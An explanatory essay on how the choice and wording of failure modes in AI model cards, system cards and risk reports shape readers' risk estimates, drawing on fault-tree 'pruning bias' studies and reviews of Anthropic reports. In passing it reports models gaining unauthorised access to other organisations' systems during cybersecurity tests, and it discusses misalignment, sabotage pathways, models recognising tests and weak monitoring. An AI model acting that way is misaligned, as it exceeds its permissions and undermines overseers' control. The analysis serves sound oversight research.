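# How the listing of failure modes in AI evaluation reports affects readers' risk estimates

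## What should a reader infer from a list of failures?

AI developers and outside testers publish reports on how AI systems behave under test. Most of these reports list ways the system can go wrong, such as a coding assistant deleting files it should have kept or a chatbot helping a stranger make a weapon. No report can list every failure mode, so authors choose which to include and how much to write about each. Those choices may change readers' estimates of how likely failure is by more than the evidence warrants.

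This question predates AI evaluation reports. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied whether people's estimates depend on the form of a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Most later experiments have used cars, patients and consumer products rather than AI systems.

### The documents and their readers

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model, with sections on its intended use, the data used to test it, results for different groups of people, and caveats. They gave two examples, for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They warned that the proposed sections were not "complete or exhaustive".

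A system card has a wider scope, covering the model and the filters, interfaces and other software around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, while Microsoft publishes similar information in its Transparency Notes. A red-team report describes a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave. It can stand alone, but Anthropic, for example, includes long red-team sections in its system cards.

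Risk reports are newer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tested the format on a single danger, that AI models acting on their own could contribute to a later catastrophe. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic now commits to a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies one release, a risk report covers all the models the company has deployed to the public and some that it uses only internally. It must also assess each threat and the overall level of risk. Outside groups write risk reports too. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

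Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for seven audiences, including machine-learning practitioners, software developers, policymakers and the people whom a model's decisions affect. Later papers give reasons to doubt that the cards serve all of them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. In the interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant wondered "how many people are going to read through all this in advance" when they are on the job. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) presents a risk disclosure for corporate buyers and regulators that begins with a summary.

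Risk reports have more kinds of readers, and they don't all see the same amount of detail. Anthropic promises the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and the report also goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. The public gets a redacted version. Outside experts sometimes see more than the public does and publish a commentary, as METR (2026) did on one section of Anthropic's February report. Journalists condense the report further. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 report led with the company raising its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

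Someone who reads only a report's summary sees a different list of failures from someone who reads the whole document, and occasionally a different risk rating. The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) originally rated the alignment risk "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low". Anthropic later corrected the summary to match.

### Four estimates that are easy to confuse

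In an invented example, a company tests a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for a user, on 10,000 tasks, and 200 end in a serious failure. If a task has several failures, the testers count it once, under the most damaging one.

| Failure mode | Failed tasks in 10,000 | Share of serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | 70 | 35% |
| Leaked credentials (passwords and access keys) | 50 | 25% |
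| False reports of success | 40 | 20% |
| Unauthorised purchases | 24 | 12% |
| Other | 16 | 8% |
| Total | 200 | 100% |

The chance of any serious failure is 200 in 10,000, or 2% per task. The chance of one named failure, deleted data, is 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%. Deleted data's share of all serious failures is 35%. A simple identity connects the three:

share of a failure = chance of that failure ÷ chance of any serious failure

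So 0.7% ÷ 2% = 35%. "35% deleted data" and "a 0.7% chance of deleted data" leave very different impressions, and a hurried reader can easily mistake the 35% share of failures for the chance of deleted data.

A failure type's share of all failures can also change when its frequency doesn't. Suppose an update prevents half of the deletions, so that 165 tasks fail instead of 200. Leaked credentials then rise from 25% to 30% of serious failures, even though the agent leaks credentials exactly as often as before. A reader who compared only the percentages in the old and new system cards would conclude that leaks had got worse.

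The number of failures on a list can't replace any of these figures. Sherman and Eisenberg considered summarising a system by counting the risks that apply to it, and noted that a count gives every risk the same probability and impact, which "could mislead report consumers". A count would give unauthorised purchases the same weight as deleted data, though the invented agent deletes data almost three times as often.

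Trust, unlike a risk estimate, is a willingness to rely on the system. It depends on the stakes and the reader's opinion of the developer as well as on the chance of failure. A hobbyist and a bank might agree that the agent fails on 2% of tasks, but only the hobbyist would use it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that published performance figures build trust among the organisations that adopt a system. That could happen even if the figures didn't change anyone's estimate of the failure rate.

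Readers can find disclosed failures alarming and still trust the developer more after reading about them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz found some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming. He still called the report "a moderately positive update overall", provided that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. This is only one expert's reaction, but it shows why asking people how far they trust a system does not measure how often they expect it to fail.

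### What an author can do with a failure

The author can report each failure in the coding agent's test results in several ways, though the agent's behaviour is the same in every case. For example, the author can name deleted data, omit it, or merge it with leaked credentials under a heading such as "harm to the user's data". The author can also split it, say into deleted files on the user's own machine (20% of serious failures) and deleted records in a company database (15%), or describe it at length, recounting the night the agent wiped a customer's records and what the customer did next.

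Additivity is the standard that a consistent reader's estimates should meet across all these versions. It is the ordinary rule of probability that the chance of a whole equals the sum of the chances of its non-overlapping parts:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B cannot both occur

The merged entry should therefore get 60%, which is 35% plus 25%. The two halves of the split entry should total 35%. A longer or more vivid description should not change the estimate unless its details narrow the event. For example, "the agent deletes data on a Sunday" cannot be more likely than "the agent deletes data", because it covers only some of the same cases.

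Omission is the interesting case, because an omitted failure has to go somewhere. On a well-made list it goes into the catch-all category, the entry for "all other problems", which stands for everything the list does not name. Suppose the author prunes the agent's list by removing false reports of success and unauthorised purchases:

| Failure mode | Full list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | 35% | 35% |
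| Leaked credentials | 25% | 25% |
| False reports of success | 20% | (in "other") |
| Unauthorised purchases | 12% | (in "other") |
| Other | 8% | 40% |

"Other" should now include the shares of both omitted categories, for a total of 8% + 20% + 12% = 40%. The shares of deleted data and leaked credentials should stay the same. Ideally, a reader who sees only the short list and has to guess the percentages would leave 40% for unlisted failures. However, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that people in fault-tree experiments do not transfer the full amount to "Other".

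Underestimating the share of "other" failures can lead a reader to overestimate a particular failure or underestimate the total, depending on how they reason. Suppose a reader gives "other" only 15% instead of 40% and spreads the missing 25 points over the two named failures, so that deleted data rises to 50%. If the reader also knows that 2% of tasks fail, they will expect 100 deletions in 10,000 tasks instead of 70. Another reader may not know the total and may estimate it by adding up 70 deletions, 50 leaks and perhaps 16 other failures. That reader has both named failures right but concludes that 136 tasks in 10,000 fail, when the true number is 200.

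Some lists have no catch-all category. If 35 of 100 failures were deletions, 25 were leaks, and 40 were of other kinds, an author could correctly report that 58% of "the failures described here" were deletions and 42% were leaks, because those percentages are out of 60. Readers would not see the other 40 failures.

Real risk reports sometimes include a catch-all. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the chapter on sabotage by AI models goes through eight named pathways and then has a short section headed "Other pathways". Mowshowitz, who read about the same eight in the August report, thought they were a reasonable list of things that could go wrong, but objected to treating everything else as ruled out once those eight were. That inference assumes that the catch-all is close to empty.

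Additivity tests whether a reader's estimates are consistent, not whether they are accurate. If a reader gives each of the agent's five entries 20%, the estimates are perfectly additive but mostly wrong. Additivity also requires categories that do not overlap, and many published categories do. Sherman and Eisenberg give the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates, which is a fairness problem, a legal problem and a social problem. If the coding agent deleted data and then falsely reported success on 10 of its 200 failed tasks, and the testers counted those tasks under both headings, a reader who estimated every entry correctly would still get a total of 105%.

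The other difficulty is that developers often state risks in words, which readers can't add up. In February, Anthropic rated its four categories of catastrophic risk on a scale from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The total risk must still be at least as high as the highest single risk, and several very low risks may together amount to a low one. If "very low" meant anything up to 1%, eight separate pathways with that rating could add up to as much as 8%.

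### Learning from a list and reacting to its wording

Readers should raise their estimate of overall failure when a list includes failures they had not counted. A manager who thought only of deletions and leaks might expect the coding agent to fail on 120 tasks in 10,000. If the full list adds 40 false reports of success, 24 unauthorised purchases and 16 other failures, the manager should raise the estimate to 200. A colleague who already knew the total was 200 should keep that estimate and use the list only to learn which kinds of failure make up the total.

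Readers can also learn from an author's choice of which failures to mention. How much they can learn depends on how the author chose them. If the short list gives the agent's two most common failures, then no omitted kind can account for more than 25% of failures, although the omitted kinds together account for 40%. If the author picked the two most expensive failures, or the two for which tests happened to exist, the list sets no such limit. The author's relationship to the system also matters. Sherman and Eisenberg point out that an independent profiler can include damaging facts that a developer would leave out, while the developer is likely to know more about how its own system fails.

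A different kind of change comes from wording alone, when people with the same knowledge give different estimates for two descriptions of the same event. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), an account of how people judge probabilities, starts from this possibility. Doctors are good subjects for testing it because they already know the common diseases, so naming one gives them no new information. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. By additivity, the probability of "none of the above" on the short list should have equaled the total for the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on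 the long list. The first averaged 50% and the second 69%.

The doctors may have taken the questions as hints, assuming that nobody would ask about appendicitis unless it were a serious candidate. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted that this might be part of the explanation but gave reasons to think it was not all of it. If a question inflated the estimate for whatever it asked about, separate groups judging a patient's chances of surviving and of dying in hospital should have given answers that added up to well over 100%. Medical students gave 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. Discrepancies like the doctors' also appeared in non-medical experiments in which people knew that the experimenters had picked the possibility at random.

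That last control is hard to apply to AI because developers don't choose the contents of a system card at random, and readers who take the mention of a failure as a sign that it is more likely are often right. A higher risk estimate after reading a longer system card is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect. A better test would randomly assign readers who already know how coding agents fail to see either the full list or the short one, then compare the estimate for "other" on the short list with the sum of the estimates for the matching entries on the full list.

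Even then, a gap between the two groups would be a failure of additivity, which proves only that at least one group's estimates are wrong. Readers would need the test results to find out which. Redelmeier and colleagues thought that a longer list may work partly by reminding people of possibilities they know about but have overlooked, and an engineer who had forgotten about unauthorised purchases is better off for the reminder.

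## What do AI reports list, and what do they leave out?

Many of the documents that accompany AI models name no failures at all. As of 1 October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, developers had filled in the section on bias, risks and limitations in only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) calculated this figure for *What's documented in AI?* by using a program to search all 32,111 cards then on the site for keywords that mark the standard sections. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reported the same figure in November 2026.

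Of the model cards, 17.4% had a section on limitations, 74.3% had one on training and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, the share covering limitations was higher, at 39%. Only 42.8% of the 74,970 models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

A limitations section does not always describe how the model fails. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found limitations of the model itself in 27.2% of the sections, limitations of the data in 30.1%, and disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 11.6%. So about 4.7% of all cards (27.2% of the 17.4% with a limitations section) discussed the model's own limitations there, as far as the program could detect. Some developers put warnings in the section on how to use the model, and 8.1% of those sections mentioned misuse or unsuitable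 uses.

Two smaller audits from the same period found similar gaps. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compares cards from companies, from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Hugging Face on 22 questions. The Hugging Face cards rarely contained anything on ethical considerations. One company wrote in its ethics section that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not say which data or whether anyone had checked the results for fairness. Researchers read a sample of 378 Hugging Face cards for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) and rarely found ethical considerations or caveats. They also found that 31% of the sections on intended use were empty.

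*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest thing to an update of the 17.4% figure. It found that 14% of 450,000 cards from July 2024 reported risks and that 96% of those repeated text from a set of 2,672 cards. Two more recent audits give much higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for a varied set of models and found that about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (2026), published in November, searched 18 cards for popular models and found material on limitations or responsible use in 12.

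These numbers don't show that documentation improved from 14% to 65% in a year or two, because Rao and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of cards, including those for obscure models, while the later audits used small samples. Comparing only popular models is fairer and gives 39% in 2022 and 67% (12 of 18) in 2026. That comparison is still uncertain, because the newer search accepted a wider range of content, and with only 18 cards the true 2026 share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. The counts do establish that a reader who opened a card at random in mid-2024 would most likely have found no risks listed.

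### Reports on the leading models

The companies that build the leading models write far more. The average Hugging Face card in 2022 had 191 words, whereas Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has 186 pages. It covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and help with chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means, roughly, that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides this threat partly by whether anyone has detected it:

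| Kind of failure | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities (a strong ability to act in secret) | Unlikely |
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown misalignment, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Unknown misalignment, severe but present only in some contexts | Expected harm is low |
| Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Risk is low |

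The two entries for unknown misalignment cover whatever the tests have missed, and Anthropic gives a judgment on each. Readers can't easily combine these judgments, because "very unlikely" describes a probability, whereas "expected harm" is probability multiplied by severity. A failure could be fairly likely and still have low expected harm if it did little damage.

Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It concludes from two of the arguments that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the arguments can justify a firmer conclusion than any one of them alone, but only to the extent that they are independent. If a current model could hide its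 aims from the behavioural tests, for example, its predecessors might have hidden theirs too.

Anthropic also has to argue that it has considered the right threats, which it does in about two pages under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". It then names four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. A separate part of the chapter covers considerations outside its scope.

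In its February report, Anthropic assessed the eight pathways to sabotage one at a time over about ten pages. In August, it assessed them together in about two pages and gave most of the space to the claims in the table. Anthropic also raised its risk rating, but readers could not tell from the contents pages whether the two changes were related.

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in June. OpenAI scored GPT-4o on several categories of danger and used the highest score as its overall rating. The model was rated "medium" overall because it scored "medium" on persuasion and lower on the other categories. The overall rating can therefore depend on which categories are included. If OpenAI had left out persuasion, GPT-4o would have received a lower rating.

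Google split its reporting on Gemini 3 Pro across several documents. The short model card covers intended uses, limitations and known issues, and reports that the model did not reach any "Critical Capability Level". A second report defines those levels for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Someone who reads only the card won't learn how Google defines the levels. The result also applies only to the dangers for which Google has defined a level.

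Meta's report on its Muse Spark model assesses the risk from the model's ability in chemistry and biology both before and after safeguards. This ability probably put the model in a high-risk category before safeguards, but Meta judged the risk remaining after them acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. Samadi considers this a strong way to present a risk because it separates what the model can do from what the product allows. It also gives readers two very different assessments of how dangerous Muse Spark is, and they need to remember which one applies.

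Developers acknowledge uncertainty in several ways. OpenAI warned in its o1 system card that its tests set a lower bound on the danger, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability. It also tested a slightly different version of the model from the one it released. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections that crossing the threshold would have required.

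OpenAI gave a more general warning in its card for GPT-4, the earliest of the eight documents. It said that the card was not comprehensive and that its examples were illustrations that could not show the full breadth of possible harms. A reader who took this warning seriously would know that the "other" category was not empty, but would still have to guess whether it held a tenth of the harms or most of them.

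A developer can also report a failure where few people will notice it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, says that Anthropic reported several declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One was a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. To judge a sevenfold increase, a reader also needs the starting rate, because the increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

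Similarly, most headlines about the August risk report focused on the misalignment rating, but The Next Web argued that the most serious disclosure was in a later chapter, which said that Anthropic had gone eleven months without running its biological weapons filters on its contractors' conversations with the models. Mowshowitz discusses further problems from the fifth chapter, including training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The report disclosed all of these problems, but a reader who relied on the headlines would have missed them.

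### How METR judged the August report

Outside experts sometimes record what they concluded from a report and why. In October 2026, METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not alter the review's conclusions.

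Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

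Two readers can arrive at the same total risk even if they disagree about every probability they used to calculate it. In the invented example below, each reader multiplies three probabilities: that a model would attempt serious harm, that it would be capable of the harm if it tried, and that the safeguards would then fail.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Model attempts serious harm | 2% | 20% |
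| Model is capable of it | 20% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail | 25% | 50% |
| Total risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total risk if capability rises to 50% | 0.25% | 5% |

Readers A and B both estimate the risk at 0.1%. A relies on the model's training and the safeguards, while B, whose reasoning is closer to METR's, relies mostly on the model's lack of ability. When a much more capable model arrives, A's estimate rises to 0.25% and B's rises to 5%, 20 times A's. Someone who had read only that both experts considered the risk low would not have expected their estimates to diverge so soon.

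According to the review, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the invented example, suppose the public evidence implied a 25% chance that safeguards would fail and the withheld examples raised it to 50%. B's estimate of the total risk would double, from 0.05% to 0.1%, but B might well call both "low". An omission can therefore mislead readers about a safeguard without changing the overall rating.

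This is the judgment of three specialists who worked from the internal version throughout, so it isn't a before-and-after measurement. It also concerns evidence rather than wording. METR learned something about the monitoring from the examples and reasonably adjusted its view, but the public could not make the same adjustment.

More access doesn't always lead to a worse opinion of a report. METR read an unredacted version for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though it wanted more analysis in places. But when METR reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research, it thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This was a criticism of the argument and not a higher estimate of the risk, since a badly supported conclusion can still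 be correct.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Here too, a reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would not know that the models may have crossed the threshold.

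### Why authors leave things out

Some omissions protect the public. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse. A step-by-step account of how testers defeated a safeguard could help someone else defeat it. This is usually a reason to withhold only the method, so a developer can often still report that testers got past a safeguard, and at what rate.

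Anthropic also redacted commercially sensitive information where it thought the public benefit did not justify disclosure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR was still free to give its main conclusions about risk and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

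A redaction matters less if the missing information had no bearing on the result. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that, except where noted, none of the four companies had withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement gives them a much better idea of what they are missing than unexplained redactions would.

Confidentiality also hinders safety work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to company researchers who read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical help with training and monitoring but find too little detail. Information that could help a competitor develop products faster may also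 help it make them safer.

Other omissions come from limits on time, space and skill. Cotra accepts that no investigation can publish everything, and cites METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. Many people who upload models to Hugging Face have no safety team or legal department. Hugging Face's own research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that users considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. A section may be blank only because the developer did not know what to write.

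A developer also has an interest in looking safe, and outsiders can rarely tell when this has influenced a report. Simula's researchers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. They concluded that Anthropic's card overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how serious the declines in safety were. They also found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did in the cards they reviewed. These findings don't establish a motive, since an omission that makes a product look better may have an innocent explanation, and a company that reports more problems than its rivals may have looked harder for them.

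Finally, an author can't list a failure that nobody has found. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and judges that no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about that danger. Developers can also miss failures that have already happened. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did.

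*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agent overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

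## Do readers allow for failures that a list leaves out?

Readers can protect themselves against omissions, whatever the author's reason for them, by assuming that the list is incomplete and allowing for failures it leaves out. Since 1978, psychologists have been testing whether people do this, most often with questions about why a car won't start.

### The car experiment

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a complicated system could fail, such as how radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit might escape. Fischhoff and colleagues drew trees with four to eight branches for a more familiar event, a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three researchers, gives the instructions and the main results.

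The researchers asked college students to think of problems serious enough to delay a driver's trip by at least a minute, and then to estimate how many of every 100 such delays came from each branch of the tree. The answers had to add up to 100. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and 93 students saw it. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief (such as vandalism), and 26 saw one without the battery, the fuel system or other engine problems.

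The researchers told every group of students that the categories named in the trees "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that they had added the last branch for anything left out.

| Cause of the delay | Full tree | Tree without ignition | Tree without a battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | (removed) |
| Starting system | 19.5% | (removed) | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | (removed) |
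| Ignition system | 14.4% | (removed) | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | (removed) |
| Mischief | 5.1% | (removed) | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Students who saw the full tree gave the starting system, ignition and mischief a total of 39.0%, and "all other problems" 7.8%. On the tree that left out those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen by 39 points to 46.8%. It rose by only 6.2 points to 14.0%, about 16% of the expected increase. On the tree without a battery, it should have risen by 53.3 points to 61.1%, but it rose by 14.9 points to 22.7%, or about 28%.

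Slovic and colleagues concluded that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind", and the average answers of the students with no ignition branch are close to what that would predict. On the full tree, the battery, the fuel system, other engine problems and "other" account for 61.1%, including 26.4% for the battery. If the students had forgotten the three missing causes altogether and scaled up the remaining answers to total 100%, they would have given the battery 26.4 ÷ 61.1, or 43.2%, and "other" 12.8%. They gave the battery exactly 43.2% and "other" 14.0%.

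Students whose tree had no battery branch did a little better at allowing for the missing causes. They gave "other" 22.7%, when it would have been 16.7% if they had forgotten those causes. Perhaps drivers notice when a list of reasons a car won't start leaves out the battery, which students who saw the full tree rated the most common cause. But the groups were small, and the difference may be due to chance.

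The benchmark figures of 46.8% and 61.1% may be too high. They come from other students' opinions, not repair records, and the full tree may have led those students to overestimate the causes it listed, since people also gave a set of problems more weight when the researchers split it into two branches. This could explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it. If the full tree inflated the figures for the starting system, ignition and mischief by half, those causes really accounted for 26% of delays instead of 39%. "Other" on the tree without ignition should then have been at least 33.8%, which is still more than double what the students gave it.

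### From shares to the chance of any failure

Because the shares had to add up to 100, leaving out a cause could only move points from one entry to another. Readers of a risk report usually care more about the overall chance of failure, which the researchers also asked about in their second study. According to Slovic and colleagues, that study replicated the first result, and people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree did.

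This is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on a list to judge how safe something is, because the students' estimates put some of the removed branches' probability in the wrong place and left some out altogether. But the 1980 chapter gives only the direction of the difference, and a drop from 5% to 4% would matter much less than a drop from 5% to 1%. As with the Stanford doctors' diagnoses, the difference alone doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

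Readers who know the overall failure rate can avoid this mistake. Slovic and colleagues mention that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, although engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. Someone who knows that rate doesn't need to add up the risks from leaks, landslides and design errors, so an omission from the list can't lower their estimate. Readers can use the invented coding agent's 200 failures in 10,000 tasks in the same way. Nobody has a comparable count of catastrophes caused by AI models, so the readers of a risk report depend much more on its list of pathways.

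### Mechanics, managers and other experts

The students may not have known much about cars, so the researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting system, ignition or mischief. The table compares their answers with the students' and with the answers people would have given if they had forgotten the removed causes or allowed for them in full.

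| | Students, no ignition | Students, no battery | Mechanics, no ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total share of the removed branches | 39.0% | 53.3% | 38.1% |
| "Other" on the full tree | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| "Other" if people forgot the removed causes | 12.8% | 16.7% | 9.7% |
| "Other" as people judged it | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
| "Other" if people allowed for them in full | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
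| Removed points that moved to "other" | 16% | 28% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the omissions. That seems too harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the removed points to "other" and the students moved 16%. The difference is larger when measured against the answers people would have given if they had forgotten the missing branches. The mechanics would then have put 9.7% in "other", and a full allowance would have been 44.1%. They put 21.5%, which is about a third of the increase needed. The students made about 4% of the increase they needed.

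However, the two groups of mechanics were very small, with 13 and 16 people, and the chapter doesn't report how much their answers varied. If the answers for "other" typically lay about 15 points from the average, the margin of error on an average of 16 answers would be about 8 points either way, and the figure for mechanics in general could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. The bottom of that range matches the students' 14.0%, so the experiment can't settle whether mechanics do better than students. It does give good evidence that mechanics fall short of the 44.1% they should have reached. That 44.1% is also uncertain, because it comes from the 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, but with a similar margin it would still be at least 35%, which is above the 30% upper limit.

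Later work suggests that knowledge does help. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) calls the shortfall "pruning bias" and compares people who knew more and less about a fault tree's subject. Those who knew more still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased. This finding fits the mechanics' figures better than the phrase "almost as insensitive" does.

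Dubé-Rioux and Russo had already extended the finding to managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Managers who were given pruned fault trees also assigned too little to "other", but they came closer to the right amount when they had to think of more causes themselves. The Stanford doctors assigned 50% to "none of the above" when the correct figure was 69%, so professionals in three quite different fields have made the same kind of mistake about their own work.

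Expertise can help only with failures the expert could have named. A mechanic can supply a missing ignition branch from memory, but Slovic and colleagues describe engineering failures for which this would not have worked. The DC-10 airliner failed on several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core. Designers had meant these systems to be independent, but the electrical cables that controlled them ran too close together.

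An engineer who knew the field well could have read a fault tree for either machine without noticing that the branch was missing. Readers of AI evaluation reports are often in this position. A security specialist may notice that a system card doesn't cover leaked passwords, but no reader can notice that it omits a failure nobody has seen yet. Readers can at best make a generous allowance for "other" failures, based on past surprises. The car experiments did not test how well people do this.

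### Why "other" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow compared three explanations of the shortfall, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "battery" brings to mind headlights left on overnight, a corroded terminal or an old battery, but "all other problems" suggests nothing in particular, so a reader who judges by examples will underestimate its probability. To isolate this explanation, Russo and Kolzow separately observed which causes people came up with for a fault. They concluded that biased availability broadly threatens the validity of likelihood estimates.

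Ambiguity arises when a reader thinks of a cause but files it under the wrong heading. For example, a loose cable between the battery and the starter motor might belong under "starting system" in the full tree. If that branch is missing, the cable should go under "other", but a reader could count it under "battery" because that heading is on the page and seems close enough. Russo and Kolzow watched how people sorted causes into categories and found that ambiguity the tree's designer could not remove added to the shortfall.

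A reader can put a failure under the wrong heading without having forgotten it. Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer's records and then reports that the task succeeded. If a short list has no entry for false reports, a reader may count both failures as deleted data. That reader would estimate the risk of "other" too low and the risk of deleted data too high, but would not underestimate the total. Clearer headings would correct this mistake but wouldn't help a reader who never thought of false reports.

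The students' low figures for "other" would be more sensible if they came from trust in the tree's author rather than a lapse of memory. The researchers' instructions described the branches on each tree as "major" deficiencies. A student who took that seriously could have reasoned that a competent author would leave out nothing important, so whatever remained must be minor.

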